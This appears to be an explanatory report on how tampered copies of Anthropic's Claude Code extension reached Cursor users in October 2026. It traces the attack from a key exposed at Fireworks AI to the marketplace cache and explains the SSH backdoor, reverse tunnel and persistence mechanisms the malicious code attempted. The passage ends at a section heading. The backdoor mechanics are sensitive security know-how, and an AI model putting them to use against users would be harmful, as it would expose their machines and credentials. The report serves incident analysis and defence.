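# How tampered copies of the Claude Code extension reached Cursor users, and what their backdoor did

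## Cursor, Claude Code and how editor extensions are delivered

On October 29, 2026, the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor served tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* of the same day reported that at most 5,000 users were affected. An attacker had added code that tried to install a backdoor, a hidden way into the machine that bypasses the normal login, and to keep it working after a restart. *An update on our recent security incident*, which Cursor published on November 13, traced the attack to an access key exposed at Fireworks AI, a supplier that ran AI models for Cursor.

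### The editor and the extension

Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and testing software, built around an AI assistant. The assistant came out in 2023 to help developers write and debug code, according to Verdict. Cursor now also offers agents, AI systems that take on a whole task and edit files or run commands to complete it. Its maker, Anysphere, built Cursor as a fork of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free editor. A fork is a separate product developed from a copy of another program's source code, so most VS Code extensions also run in Cursor. An extension is an add-on program that runs inside the editor and adds features such as support for another programming language.

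SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor took effect on August 14, 2026. On November 30, SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. *Cursor Is Now Grok Build* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the editor itself, existing agent sessions and support for other companies' models all carried over. The main change was a rewritten window for managing agents, which no longer depends on VS Code's internals, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Cursor更名Grok Build*, 2026). The incident happened a month before the renaming, and Cursor's notices about it use the old name.

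Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the Claude model reads the project, drafts a plan, edits the files and runs commands. It works in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands, and the extension puts the same agent into a panel beside the code. According to Anthropic's guide, *Use Claude Code in VS Code*, the panel adds side-by-side views of each proposed change, a way to point Claude at particular lines of a file, and plans that the user can edit before accepting them. The extension contains its own copy of the command-line program and uses that program's version number. Extension 2.1.313, one of the two versions the attacker imitated, should therefore contain Claude Code 2.1.313.

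Cursor has its own agents, but one practical reason to install a competitor's is that any paid Claude plan covers the Claude Code extension. A developer who already has a plan can use the extension without giving up a familiar editor. Anthropic provides an install link for Cursor next to the one for VS Code. However, a third party delivers the extension to Cursor users, and Anthropic takes no responsibility for that delivery. The guide describes extension marketplaces as third-party software that Anthropic "doesn't endorse, maintain, or audit".

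### Microsoft's marketplace, Open VSX and Cursor's marketplace

VS Code itself gets its extensions from the Visual Studio Marketplace, which Microsoft runs. Microsoft scans each new package with several antivirus engines and runs it in an isolated test environment to watch how it behaves. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) reports that the company reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code in the first months of 2025 and removed 110 of them. When Microsoft removes an extension for malware, VS Code also uninstalls users' existing copies.

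Makers of VS Code forks cannot rely on that service, because Microsoft intends it for its own products. Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX and software sovereignty in the era of AI-driven developer tools* gives this as the reason for Open VSX, a public extension registry that any compatible editor can use. The foundation, a nonprofit based in Brussels, runs the registry. By March 2026, Open VSX held more than 10,000 extensions from over 6,500 publishers and served more than 300 million downloads a month, according to Loungou's *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (2026). Editors from Amazon, Google and IBM depend on it, as does Cursor, which also supports the registry.

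Cursor's extension marketplace, which users see in the editor's extensions pane, has drawn on Open VSX since June 2025. *Extension Marketplace Changes*, the Cursor forum post that announced the switch, advised users to ask the developer of any missing extension to publish it on Open VSX. It also said that users can download an extension as a file and drag it into the editor, or point Cursor at a different marketplace, which Cursor does not officially support.

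The same extension can thus reach users by different routes, and a problem on one route need not affect the other. The software company JetBrains explains in *Update, disable, and uninstall* that its ReSharper extension updates from Microsoft's marketplace in VS Code and from Open VSX in Cursor.

Cursor has a separate store for plugins called the Cursor Marketplace, which it lists among the things the attack did not affect. Some outside accounts use that name for the extension marketplace, including *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026), an analysis of the malicious code for the security company Phorion.

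### An ordinary update, step by step

On a normal day a new version of the Claude Code extension travels to a Cursor user like this:

1. Anthropic gives the version a number and packs it into installable files, with separate builds for macOS and Windows.
2. Anthropic submits the files to the Visual Studio Marketplace and to Open VSX.
3. Open VSX checks them before publication. Its software looks for extensions that imitate another publisher's name, for passwords or keys left in the package by accident, and for known malicious patterns. It holds suspicious uploads back for review.
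4. Cursor's extension marketplace picks up the new version from Open VSX. This should happen within a day, as a Cursor employee told a puzzled extension developer in a 2025 forum thread, *Dbt extension not visible in marketplace?*.
5. Cursor's marketplace keeps a copy in a cache, a store of files held ready so that it need not fetch them from the source for every request.
6. The editor on the user's machine asks the marketplace for newer versions, downloads the file and installs it. The new code runs when the editor next loads the extension.

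Caches are common wherever many people want the same file. They make downloads faster and reduce the load on the source, which matters particularly to Open VSX because it announced limits on sustained, high-volume automated traffic in March 2026. But a cache is also one more place where the file could be altered. Open VSX examines what Anthropic submits, but that examination would not detect any later changes to the copy in Cursor's cache.

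Digital signatures are one way to detect changes made to an extension between publication and installation, which a scan at the registry cannot catch. Microsoft's marketplace signs every extension when it publishes it, and VS Code checks the signature at installation, as Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security* explains. The signature is computed from the exact contents of the file, so even a small later change makes the check fail.

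Most users receive extension updates without doing anything. When a forum member asked in 2025 whether the move to Open VSX meant reinstalling anything, Cursor replied that updates would arrive automatically once they were on Open VSX. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports that Phorion's chief technology officer told Ars Technica that automatic updates were still the default at the time of the incident. Users can turn them off in the settings, but they would then have to update Claude Code manually and often to stay current, since Anthropic releases new versions frequently. Its guide, for example, ties separate features or fixes to versions 2.1.295, 2.1.299, 2.1.300 and 2.1.304.

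Automatic updates normally improve security because they deliver fixes to people who would never have looked for them, but they deliver a malicious release just as fast. In June 2026, Microsoft made VS Code wait two hours by default before installing an extension update, to give people a chance to notice a malicious release (InfoQ, 2026). InfoQ mentions a user of pnpm, a tool that installs JavaScript packages, who credited a similar delay with stopping two attacks in a few months. It is unclear whether Cursor had adopted the two-hour wait by October. Forks can lag behind the original, and users on Cursor's forum were already asking for a newer VS Code base in 2025. In any case, a two-hour wait would have ended long before the 11 hours were over.

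### What an extension can reach

VS Code extensions, unlike phone apps, don't have to ask before they open a user's files. They run in a component called the extension host, which has the same permissions as the editor, according to VS Code's documentation. An extension can therefore do whatever the editor can, including reading and writing files, sending data over the network and starting other programs. Hall describes the same arrangement in Cursor.

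The editor in turn has the permissions of the person who started it. An extension can therefore normally open any file the developer can open without typing an administrator password, including files outside the current project. These may include a company's source code and the credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) that give access to its servers. System-wide changes, such as turning on a system service, usually require administrator rights, which an editor does not ordinarily have.

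Claude Code needs this much freedom to read a project, change its files and run its tests. It has permission prompts, and in Manual mode Claude asks before it edits a file or runs most commands. But the prompts only limit what the AI model does through the extension, not the extension's own code, which is already running before the user types anything to Claude.

Since version 1.97, VS Code has shown a dialog when a user first installs an extension from an outside publisher, asking whether the user trusts that publisher. The answer applies to the publisher's name, so a user who chose to trust Anthropic months ago has not evaluated the particular file that arrives under that name today.

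### SSH keys, reverse tunnels and persistence

The backdoor relied on standard tools for remote access, which developers use every day for honest purposes.

Secure Shell (SSH) is a way to log in to a computer over a network and run commands on it. Developers often use it to work on rented servers. They can log in with a password, but many prefer a pair of cryptographic keys. The developer keeps the private key secret on their own computer and can safely share the public key. To give someone access to an account on a server, an administrator adds that person's public key as a line in a text file, the account's list of authorized keys. Anyone who can prove they hold the matching private key can then log in without a password. A line can end with a label such as "work laptop", which helps people identify the key but has no effect on who gets in.

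Personal computers can have such a list too. It sits in the user's home folder, so any program that runs as the user can normally add a line to it. But Hall points out that the holder of the private key can log in only if the SSH service, the program that waits for incoming logins, is running. On a Mac, the setting for this is called Remote Login. Many people never turn it on because they don't need to log in to their laptop from somewhere else.

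Even with the service on, most laptops are hard to reach from the internet, because home routers and office firewalls usually block connections that start outside. They allow connections that start inside, which web browsing requires. In a reverse tunnel, the machine inside opens a connection to an outside server and keeps it open so that the server can send traffic back through it. For example, a weather station behind a farmer's router can keep a tunnel open to a technician's server, and the technician can then log in from the office without changing the router's settings. Developers use the same method to show a client an unfinished website that exists only on their own computer.

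A tunnel ends when the computer shuts down, unless something opens it again. In security, persistence means arrangements that make a program start again after a restart, or that outlast the program that set them up. Backup tools and chat programs use the first kind to start automatically. On macOS they can use a LaunchAgent, a small file that tells the system what to start when the user logs in. Windows has scheduled tasks and a Startup folder. An updater that keeps running after the user deletes the application it came with is a common example of the second kind.

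A backdoor can consist entirely of such parts. The weather station's tunnel may be technically identical to an intruder's, but the farmer knows about the technician and agreed to the arrangement. The tampered copies tried to set up all of these parts on users' machines without their consent: an extra line in the list of authorized keys, a running SSH service, a reverse tunnel to the attacker's server, and a LaunchAgent or Windows equivalent to reopen the tunnel.

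## From a key exposed at Fireworks AI to Cursor's internal credentials

The attacker could put files into Cursor's extension marketplace because they had stolen a credential for the cache behind it. Cursor described how they got it in its November 13 update. A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of old user sessions. Credentials left in a few of those sessions gave access to some of the online tools that Cursor uses, and data taken from Cursor's internal systems contained the credential for the cache. Cursor describes the attacker using valid credentials and doesn't mention a software flaw.

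### The key and the shared storage

Fireworks AI runs AI models on its machines for other companies, which send it requests and pay for the computing. Using a model to produce answers is called inference, and teaching it from examples is called training. Fireworks is a San Mateo company that started in 2022 and has more than 10,000 customers, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Cursor used it for both training and inference, as Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026) reports.

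The training work probably explains why Fireworks had access to old sessions. Cursor kept them in a storage bucket (a container for files on a cloud service) that it used to share data with Fireworks. It described the contents as data it was allowed to use for model training, and elsewhere described the bucket as storage for "historical offline analysis". It did not explain what Fireworks did with the files.

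Cursor gave Fireworks a read-only access key to the bucket. The attacker used it to copy the files, but could not change them or plant new ones. An access key usually works for anyone who has it, unless its owner adds conditions, such as limiting it to certain network addresses. Cursor has not said whether this key had any such conditions. It has since tightened network restrictions at its service providers, where it could, to stop people from using stolen credentials elsewhere.

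### Credentials left in the traces

The bucket held coding agent traces, which are stored records of sessions between users and an AI coding agent. A trace can include the user's requests, the agent's replies, the contents of files the agent opened and the output of commands it ran. Most of the traces dated from 2025, and all came from sessions with Privacy Mode off. Privacy Mode is a setting that lets users keep their data out of model training.

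Traces are useful for training because they show how a real programming task went, including the mistakes, but this also makes them sensitive. If a developer asks an agent why a program can't connect to its database, the agent may open the settings file, and the database password in that file then becomes part of the trace. Developers also paste keys into the chat. Companies can use software to find and redact (blank out) credentials, but software that checks for familiar patterns can miss a credential in an unusual format. Cursor acknowledged that a small number of the traces contained credentials its redaction had missed. It did not say how they were missed or what kind of redaction it had used.

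If the credentials the attacker used came from sessions in 2025, they had stayed valid for at least nine months. Replacing credentials regularly limits this kind of damage because old copies stop working, even if nobody knows they exist.

Cursor gave two figures for the traces, each with a different base. The first is that the attacker obtained traces from "fewer than 0.05%" of users. The sentence begins "For users not using Privacy Mode", so the figure most naturally means a share of the users outside Privacy Mode. It could also mean a share of all users, with everyone affected being outside Privacy Mode, and Le Monde Informatique gives it as a share of Cursor's users in general. If a service had a million users, half of them outside Privacy Mode, the first reading would mean fewer than 250 people and the second fewer than 500. Cursor did not publish the number of people affected, but said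 it had identified and notified each of them.

The second figure is the share of customers who had API credentials in the stolen data, which was less than 0.01%. An API credential lets a program use an online service on someone's account, often at that person's expense. Cursor did not define "customers". A customer may be one person or a company with hundreds of users, so the two percentages aren't enough to calculate what fraction of the affected users lost a credential.

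Both figures are unrelated to the 5,000 users who may have received the tampered copies. The traces could include people who never installed Claude Code, and they probably leave out most people who received a tampered copy.

The percentages are also a poor guide to how much the theft mattered, because even one working credential could be enough for the next step.

### From the traces to Cursor's tools

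The attacker started with the credentials in the traces and reached what Cursor called "select SaaS tools", which Cursor didn't name. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that runs on a supplier's servers and that a company's staff usually open in a web browser.

A plausible explanation for how credentials from users' coding sessions could open tools belonging to Cursor is that some of the sessions were Cursor's own. Its engineers presumably write software with Cursor, and an agent working on an internal project would come across internal credentials just as it would a customer's on the customer's project. Alternatively, someone outside the company, such as a contractor, may have had credentials for one of these tools. Cursor has confirmed neither explanation.

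From the tools, the attacker got several kinds of data:

- some archived source code repositories, the stores in which programmers keep a project's files and their history. Cursor described these as non-production code, meaning that they did not hold the software it currently runs. Some contained business contact information.
- a limited amount of customer support data and email conversations
- product usage metrics and contact details
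- summaries of some conversations with coding agents
- some credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support team

The last item affects people who may never have had a trace in the bucket. A user who sent a key to support while reporting a fault could have had it exposed this way, whatever their privacy setting. Cursor gives no figure for these credentials, and the 0.01% in its account of the traces probably doesn't include them.

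Cursor says the attacker did not get the prompts or code of Privacy Mode users, so the summaries of agent conversations should all come from other users. Cursor did not say how many people the summaries concern or how much detail they contain.

Finally, the attacker used a stolen credential to place the tampered copies directly in the marketplace's cache. Cursor wrote only that this credential came from exposed internal system data. Old source code is a common place for forgotten credentials, because a repository's history keeps any key that a programmer wrote into a file and later deleted. After the attack, Cursor added scanning for secrets to all its code repositories. That would make sense if the credential came from an archived repository, but it is also a normal precaution after any credential theft.

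### What the attacker did not reach

Cursor published a list of what the attack did not affect. Besides the prompts and code of Privacy Mode users, it includes:

- the production systems that run Cursor, and data that users are sending to it now
- the Cursor app and its official updates. Cursor ships these from a separate code hosting system that the attacker never accessed, and the attacker did not get the keys that sign releases.
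- every other extension in the extension marketplace
- active inference requests
- customers' code repositories
- Cursor's other products, such as Cloud Agents for customer teams, and those of its parent SpaceX's AI division

The second item probably matters most for the scale of the incident, because with the power to sign and ship the editor itself, the attacker could have reached far more people than those who downloaded one extension on one day.

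The item about customers' repositories means only that the attacker did not get into the places where customers store their projects. A trace can contain parts of any file that the agent opened, so the attacker may still have obtained some code from users whose traces were in the bucket. Cursor's promise about prompts and code covers only users in Privacy Mode.

The list is based on Cursor's own investigation, which outside forensic experts supported. Cursor's account begins "It started at Fireworks", but Cursor also accepted part of the responsibility, writing that the incident involved "data we stored and shared, credentials we issued, and systems we operate".

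### What Fireworks disclosed

Fireworks has described two intrusions in October, in a first bulletin on October 9 and an updated one on November 9.

On October 6, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had used them to read environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to supply passwords and keys. These variables belonged to evaluation jobs, which are automated runs that test how well a model performs, and they included API keys and tokens that customers had stored with Fireworks as secrets. At that point Fireworks had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

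Fireworks then brought in Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. By November 9 the investigators had found that the early October incident also affected account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the intruder had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). The billing data included invoices, addresses and account balances, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the updated bulletin. Fireworks does not store payment card numbers.

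The other intrusion came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on October 23. The next day, the intruder used the provider to get into those machines and ran an unauthorized workload there, which Fireworks said "led to additional customer data impact". The intruder reached tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to an unnamed person cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, 杨 reports, and has not seen a successful one into its customer-facing systems since October 25.

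Fireworks has found no evidence that prompts, answers or other inference traffic leaked in either intrusion, which is consistent with Cursor's statement that active inference requests were safe. By default, Fireworks' inference service does not retain this data. As David points out, Fireworks had not explained by mid-November how the intruder first obtained its internal credentials. Its investigation was still going on.

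### Which incident exposed Cursor's key

The two companies' accounts are consistent, but neither shows which of the October intrusions exposed the key. Cursor wrote that Fireworks had exposed it and linked to Fireworks' general list of security bulletins. Cursor did not say when the attacker got the key or copied the traces, or when Fireworks first warned it. Fireworks' disclosures mostly concern its own systems and the data in its customers' accounts, whereas the bucket belonged to Cursor.

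Some evidence suggests that Cursor's key was exposed through the misuse of credentials that Fireworks found on October 6. The intruder was taking secrets, and a storage key is the kind of thing a company keeps as a secret. That timing would also have given the attacker about three weeks before October 29 to copy the traces, search them for credentials and explore Cursor's tools. However, the secrets in Fireworks' first bulletin were ones that customers had stored for evaluation jobs. Cursor's key was for sharing data with Fireworks, which may have kept it somewhere else.

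The October 24 intrusion is also plausible. Engineers who train models need access to training data, so a key to Cursor's traces could well have been on a development machine. Everything that followed would then have happened within five days, which is fast but possible for someone who can search stolen files automatically. In a report mainly about the October 24 intrusion, a Fireworks spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was working with customers "to manage the incident, including Notion, Cursor and others" (Claims Journal). This is weak evidence, though, because the spokesperson may have meant both intrusions.

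Two other customers have traced incidents to Fireworks, and Uber's resembles Cursor's. Uber reported that someone accessed its data with a service provider's compromised credentials, and that it cut its data connections after the provider warned it on October 9 (Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026)). Uber's notice doesn't name the provider, but TechCrunch reported that it was Fireworks. The incident exposed more than 149,000 driver's license records, according to Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*. David reports that the intruder read the data on October 7 from cloud storage that Uber had built for the provider, so by then someone was already using credentials from Fireworks to open a customer's storage. That makes an early October theft of Cursor's key more likely, but doesn't establish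 it. If anything, the dates for Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, make such an early theft less likely. Notion (2026) first heard from Fireworks on November 2, and the stolen data included transcripts of AI chats from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Notion doesn't specify which intrusion was responsible.

Cursor deactivated the key after its monitoring detected unauthorized activity, and it doesn't mention an earlier warning from Fireworks. That doesn't settle when the key leaked either. If it leaked in early October, Fireworks may not have realized it was among the stolen secrets, and if it leaked on October 24, there was little time to warn anyone.

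### Who was responsible

Fireworks attributed the early October incident to a cybercriminal group, which Greig describes as well known and "financially motivated" but does not name. 杨 attributes the whole series of intrusions to a profit-seeking gang, while Claims Journal reports that the evidence linked the group to the early October incident and that Fireworks gave no information about who was behind the later one. It is safer to attribute only the early October incident to the group. Fireworks wrote that "the unauthorized third party" entered its development machines on October 24, which sounds like the same intruder, but companies use this phrase for any intruder they don't name.

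Fireworks connected the attack to LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to large language models and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. Google's threat intelligence team and its security subsidiary Mandiant had warned about the practice a week before Fireworks' update. They had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some organizations had run up as much as $1 million in charges before cutting off the access (Greig). Companies that run models for others are an obvious target. On October 21, the hosting company Railway disclosed that an intruder may have read its customers' environment variables. Cooper (2026) wrote in Railway's *Security Disclosure* that the intrusion seemed to be part of a series of attacks on platform companies aimed at compromising AI inference providers. Railway did not mention Fireworks or any particular group.

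Neither Cursor nor Fireworks has publicly tied the group to the tampered copies of the Claude Code extension. Cursor describes one attacker who obtained the key, searched the tools and published the files, but it doesn't identify the attacker, suggest a motive, or say that this was the person or group that broke into Fireworks. On November 15, David noted that no public statement confirmed that a single intrusion was behind the incidents at Cursor, Uber and Notion.

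An LLMjacking group would have had a reason to attack Cursor's users. Developers' computers often hold API keys for AI models, and a backdoor on thousands of those computers could have supplied many more keys to sell. But the computers also hold source code and credentials for company servers, which would interest other criminals and spies. Google's researchers found that some groups now specialize in breaking in and then hand the access to others who make money from it. So even if the group that Fireworks blamed did steal Cursor's key, someone else may have used it.

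## How the tampered copies were placed in the marketplace and who received them

On October 29 the attacker used a credential from Cursor's internal data to put tampered copies of the Claude Code extension directly on the cache behind the extension marketplace. Cursor has not named the service that hosts the cache, explained what the credential was for, or said whether the attacker could also have used it to replace the marketplace's other extensions, which were unaffected.

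### A changed copy of an unchanged release

A reply in *Extension not searchable / stuck on old version in Cursor Marketplace*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes the marketplace as a mirror of Open VSX. A mirror can lag behind its source, but the file for any version it offers should be identical to the source's. On October 29, the marketplace's files for two versions of the Claude Code extension differed from those on Open VSX.

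The attacker changed the files in the cache, the last place they were stored before reaching the user's editor. Anthropic did not publish the tampered copies, and Cursor found that Open VSX never had them, so both could have inspected their own copies and found nothing wrong.

Where the files were changed also limited who could receive them. Developers who used VS Code with Microsoft's marketplace got their files by another route, as did users of other editors that draw on Open VSX. Cursor users who had downloaded the extension file from Open VSX and dragged it into the editor should also have avoided the tampered copies. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Microsoft's threat intelligence team as stating that the malicious packages never appeared on the Visual Studio Marketplace. Microsoft added that the incident did not affect Claude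 Code's npm package, which developers can install to use the agent in a terminal, and that Anthropic had told it the attacker had not compromised Anthropic's systems.

### What users could see

A Cursor user had almost no way to notice the change from inside the editor. The tampered copies used the extension's real identifier, anthropic.claude-code, as Rojas points out, and had the version numbers a user would expect that week. The attacker did not use the common trick of creating a lookalike with a slightly misspelled name. Someone who searched for Claude Code in the extensions pane would have found the usual entry, and someone with automatic updates on could have received a tampered copy without searching.

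The extension's contents were also nearly all genuine. *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026), by OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious software packages, compared the unpacked version 2.1.313 with the normal extension and found that only one file was different. The attacker had left the Claude Code program inside the package unchanged, so a user who gave Claude a task would probably have seen it work as usual.

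Some extensions in Cursor's marketplace have a check mark next to the publisher's name to show that the publisher's identity has been verified. In March 2026 a developer applied for one on Cursor's forum (vida_xie (2026), in *Extension Verification*). The questions were whether the developer had a website, whether Open VSX had verified the publisher's name, and whether the website and the Open VSX page linked to each other. Cursor added the check mark the same day. Passing this test shows that the name really belongs to the publisher, and in that sense Anthropic's name on the tampered copies was correct. The check mark could not show whether the file in the cache was the one Anthropic had submitted.

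### Whether Cursor checks signatures

A signature check at installation, like the one in VS Code, could in principle have exposed the swap. Cursor does not appear to have said publicly whether its editor runs such a check on files from Cursor's marketplace. In its first notice, on October 29, Cursor wrote that it had rotated its keys before bringing the marketplace back, but it did not specify what the keys were for. They may have been passwords for the storage. In November Cursor wrote that the attack had exposed no "release signing keys", but this referred to the Cursor app and its official updates. The November update lists a rebuilt marketplace and a check of every other extension among the completed measures, but no change to how the editor verifies signatures.

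Cursor began as a copy of VS Code, so it may have inherited VS Code's check. At least one Cursor user has had an installation fail with an error about signature verification not having run, so some version of the editor seems to have had such a check. But that error involved a different extension and doesn't show how Cursor treated Claude Code in October 2026.

In its instructions to users, Cursor assumes that the tampered copies could install and run, so any check in place did not stop them. The editor may not have checked signatures on files from this marketplace, or it may have accepted unsigned files. Cursor's own systems may instead have signed files as they left the cache, in which case a valid signature would only have confirmed that the file came from Cursor. No public evidence favors any of these explanations over the others.

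A signature would not have helped against the attack on Nx Console in May 2026. Nx Console is an extension for working with Nx, a tool for managing large software projects, and it had more than 2.2 million installations. Kurmi (2026), in *Nx Console VS Code Extension Compromised*, traces the attack to a GitHub token stolen from a project contributor in an earlier attack. The token led to the project's publishing credentials, which the attacker used on May 18 to publish a malicious version, 18.95.0, on Microsoft's marketplace. The marketplace would have signed it like any other release from the project. With Claude Code, the attacker left the official release alone and changed a copy further along the distribution chain. The two attacks also reached different users. Open VSX never carried the malicious Nx Console, and the tampered Claude Code did not reach VS Code users with Microsoft's marketplace.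 The Nx team removed its bad release after 11 minutes, compared with about 11 hours at Cursor. Microsoft first counted 28 installations of the malicious Nx Console, but Nx's chief executive, Jeff Cross, later said the number might exceed 6,000.

### Versions and platforms

The affected versions are 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, for macOS and Windows. Cursor named only 2.1.313 in its first notice and wrote that it had no evidence of a problem with other versions, but it added 2.1.312 by the next day. Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese edition of the revised notice, dates the revision to 11:30 am Pacific time on October 30 and gives the same exposure window for both versions.

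The revision also changed the list of known bad files. Security notices usually identify a malicious file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Two different files practically never have the same hash, so a company can search its machines for a match. The first notice listed hashes for two packages, one for Macs and one for Windows, both labeled 2.1.313. The revised notice lists four, a Mac and a Windows package for each version. Only one of the four hashes was in the first notice. It belongs to the Windows package that Cursor originally labeled 2.1.313 and now lists as 2.1.312. The Mac hash from the first notice is not in the new list, and Cursor did not explain whether it had been listed by mistake or belonged to a fifth tampered file. A company that searched for the two original hashes on October 29 would have missed three of the four packages now listed.

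The four packages are for Macs with Apple processors and Windows computers with 64-bit Intel or AMD processors. Cursor lists no package for Intel Macs or Windows computers with Arm processors, but it has not explicitly said that these computers were unaffected. Its instructions apply to everyone who installed either version from its marketplace on macOS or Windows during the window.

Cursor does not name Linux among the affected platforms and lists no Linux package, yet its notice includes traces to look for on Linux machines. This is probably because the malicious code contained instructions for all three systems, as reported in The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). The attacker could have put that code only into packages for the other two systems. On the public evidence, Linux users of Cursor would have received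 the genuine extension.

A tampered copy can have the same version number as a genuine one. Developers who installed 2.1.313 in VS Code from Microsoft's marketplace, for example, had the genuine extension. To tell which one they have, Cursor users with 2.1.313 need to know where the file came from and when it arrived, or look for the traces that the malicious code leaves behind. By October 30, Anthropic had published version 2.1.314 on both Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace, according to The Hacker News, and no known tampered copy uses that number. But installing the newer version doesn't undo what an earlier tampered copy may already have done to the machine.

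### The exposure window

According to Cursor, the exposure lasted from about 2:27 am to about 1:35 pm Pacific Daylight Time on October 29, or about 11 hours. In Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which many computer logs use, that is about 09:27 to 20:35.

On Thursday, October 29, the tampered copies were available from 9:27 am to 8:35 pm in London and from 10:27 am to 9:35 pm in Paris and Berlin, which covered most of the European working day. On the US east coast they were available from 5:27 am to 4:35 pm, and in California overnight and through the morning. Many users would have had Cursor open during those hours and could have received an automatic update, but Cursor has not published a breakdown of recipients by country or hour.

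The window covers when a user could download a tampered copy, but the malicious code could still run after the window closed. Someone whose editor fetched the file at 1:30 pm still had it at 2 pm, after Cursor had removed it from the marketplace. A developer who received the update in the morning might not have restarted the editor until the next day. Cursor's instructions therefore depend on when a user installed or updated the extension, and anyone who meets that condition needs to check their machine even if they did not use Claude Code that Thursday.

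People who had the genuine 2.1.313 before the window opened were probably safe unless they reinstalled it, because editors check for a higher version number and the tampered copies did not have one. The people most exposed were those installing Claude Code for the first time that day and those whose editors were updating from an older version.

### What "at most 5,000 users" counts

On October 29, Cursor wrote that "at most 5,000 users were affected". On November 13, it wrote that at most 5,000 users had "requested specific cached versions" of the extension on the day of the incident and "potentially received the malicious build". Before this second statement, The Hacker News had reported the figure as the number of users who installed the malicious version.

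The November wording is more reliable. An editor sends a request when it asks the marketplace for a file, so Cursor presumably got the number from records of those requests. For the malicious code to run, the download had to succeed, the file had to be a tampered one, and the editor had to install and load it. Even then, the attacker could log in to the machine only if the backdoor worked, and on most machines it did not. So 5,000 is an upper limit on the people who received a tampered copy. Cursor has not published how many machines ran the malicious code or how many the attacker entered.

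The number of people who received a tampered copy could be quite a bit lower than 5,000. Cursor refers to requests made "on October 29", which may mean the whole day. If so, the figure could include people who requested one of the two versions at 1 am, before the attacker had changed anything, and received the genuine file. Cursor may already have excluded them, but it has not explained its method.

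However, the limit applies to users, who may each have several computers. A developer running Cursor with automatic updates on both a laptop and an office desktop could have received two tampered copies and still count as one user. In theory, then, more machines than users could have been affected, although nobody outside Cursor can estimate how many more.

The figure was 5,000 when Cursor listed only version 2.1.313, and it was still 5,000 two weeks later, when the list also included 2.1.312. Perhaps Cursor had counted requests for both versions from the start, or perhaps it had chosen a round number high enough to cover the addition. Either way, 5,000 looks more like a cautious upper limit than an exact count. Cursor promised on the first day to contact affected users directly, and by November 13 it reported that it had contacted all of them, so it evidently has a list of names, though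 it has not published how many are on it.

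## Early reports that blamed Anthropic's official release

Cursor wrote from the first version of its notice that Anthropic had not developed the tampered copy, but it did not explain until November 13 how the file had entered the marketplace. In the two weeks before that explanation, security firms and journalists had to judge the file's origin from the file itself, the public registries and short company statements. Several early accounts blamed Anthropic's own release.

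### What security firms wrote on October 30

OpenSourceMalware reported that someone had compromised the official Claude Code extension. It said that the malicious version 2.1.313 had been published on Open VSX and that its own sample came from there. If so, the attacker would have needed Anthropic's publishing access or a way around the registry's controls, and users of every editor that gets extensions from Open VSX could have received the file.

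The group also named the Anthropic employee who owned the extension's Open VSX listing, and said an attacker might have compromised this person. Its only evidence was the listing, and it admitted that it did not yet know how the attack had happened. Cursor's later findings show that Anthropic's publishing played no part in the attack.

Later in the same post, the group wrote that the origin of the folder it had analyzed "is not established". This contradicts the opening, because a sample known to come from Open VSX would have an established origin. The group's findings showed that this copy was malicious, but not that anyone had compromised Anthropic's official release or the systems that distribute it. The folder may have come from an affected computer. The group thanked an outside contact for alerting it during the attack, and because Cursor's marketplace draws on Open VSX, a file from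 a Cursor user could easily be mistaken for an Open VSX file.

OpenSourceMalware also created a threat report for version 2.1.313 on Microsoft's marketplace as a precaution, but wrote that it could confirm only the Open VSX version as malicious. The Microsoft version was genuine, so anyone who looked it up on OpenSourceMalware would have found a warning about a genuine file.

Hall, writing for Phorion, correctly placed the malicious file on Cursor's marketplace but titled the analysis "Official Claude Code Extension Compromise". That title was accurate if "official" meant the extension listed under Anthropic's name, but wrong if it meant the release that Anthropic had published. Hall did not accuse Anthropic of losing control of its systems.

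Hall also reported that Cursor had pulled version 2.1.313 from npm and VS Code's registry. Cursor runs neither, so only Anthropic or the registries' operators could normally have removed it. If someone did withdraw the genuine version, it was probably a precaution, since Microsoft's threat intelligence team found that the incident had affected neither registry. But a version that disappears from several places at once looks like a bad release to an outsider.

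Hall advised organizations to look for any use of 2.1.313 and to call in incident responders wherever they found it. Companies whose developers had the genuine 2.1.313 in VS Code would have spent time and money on an unnecessary response. The search would also have missed Cursor users with a tampered 2.1.312, which could have left a backdoor in place.

### Socket's check of the registries

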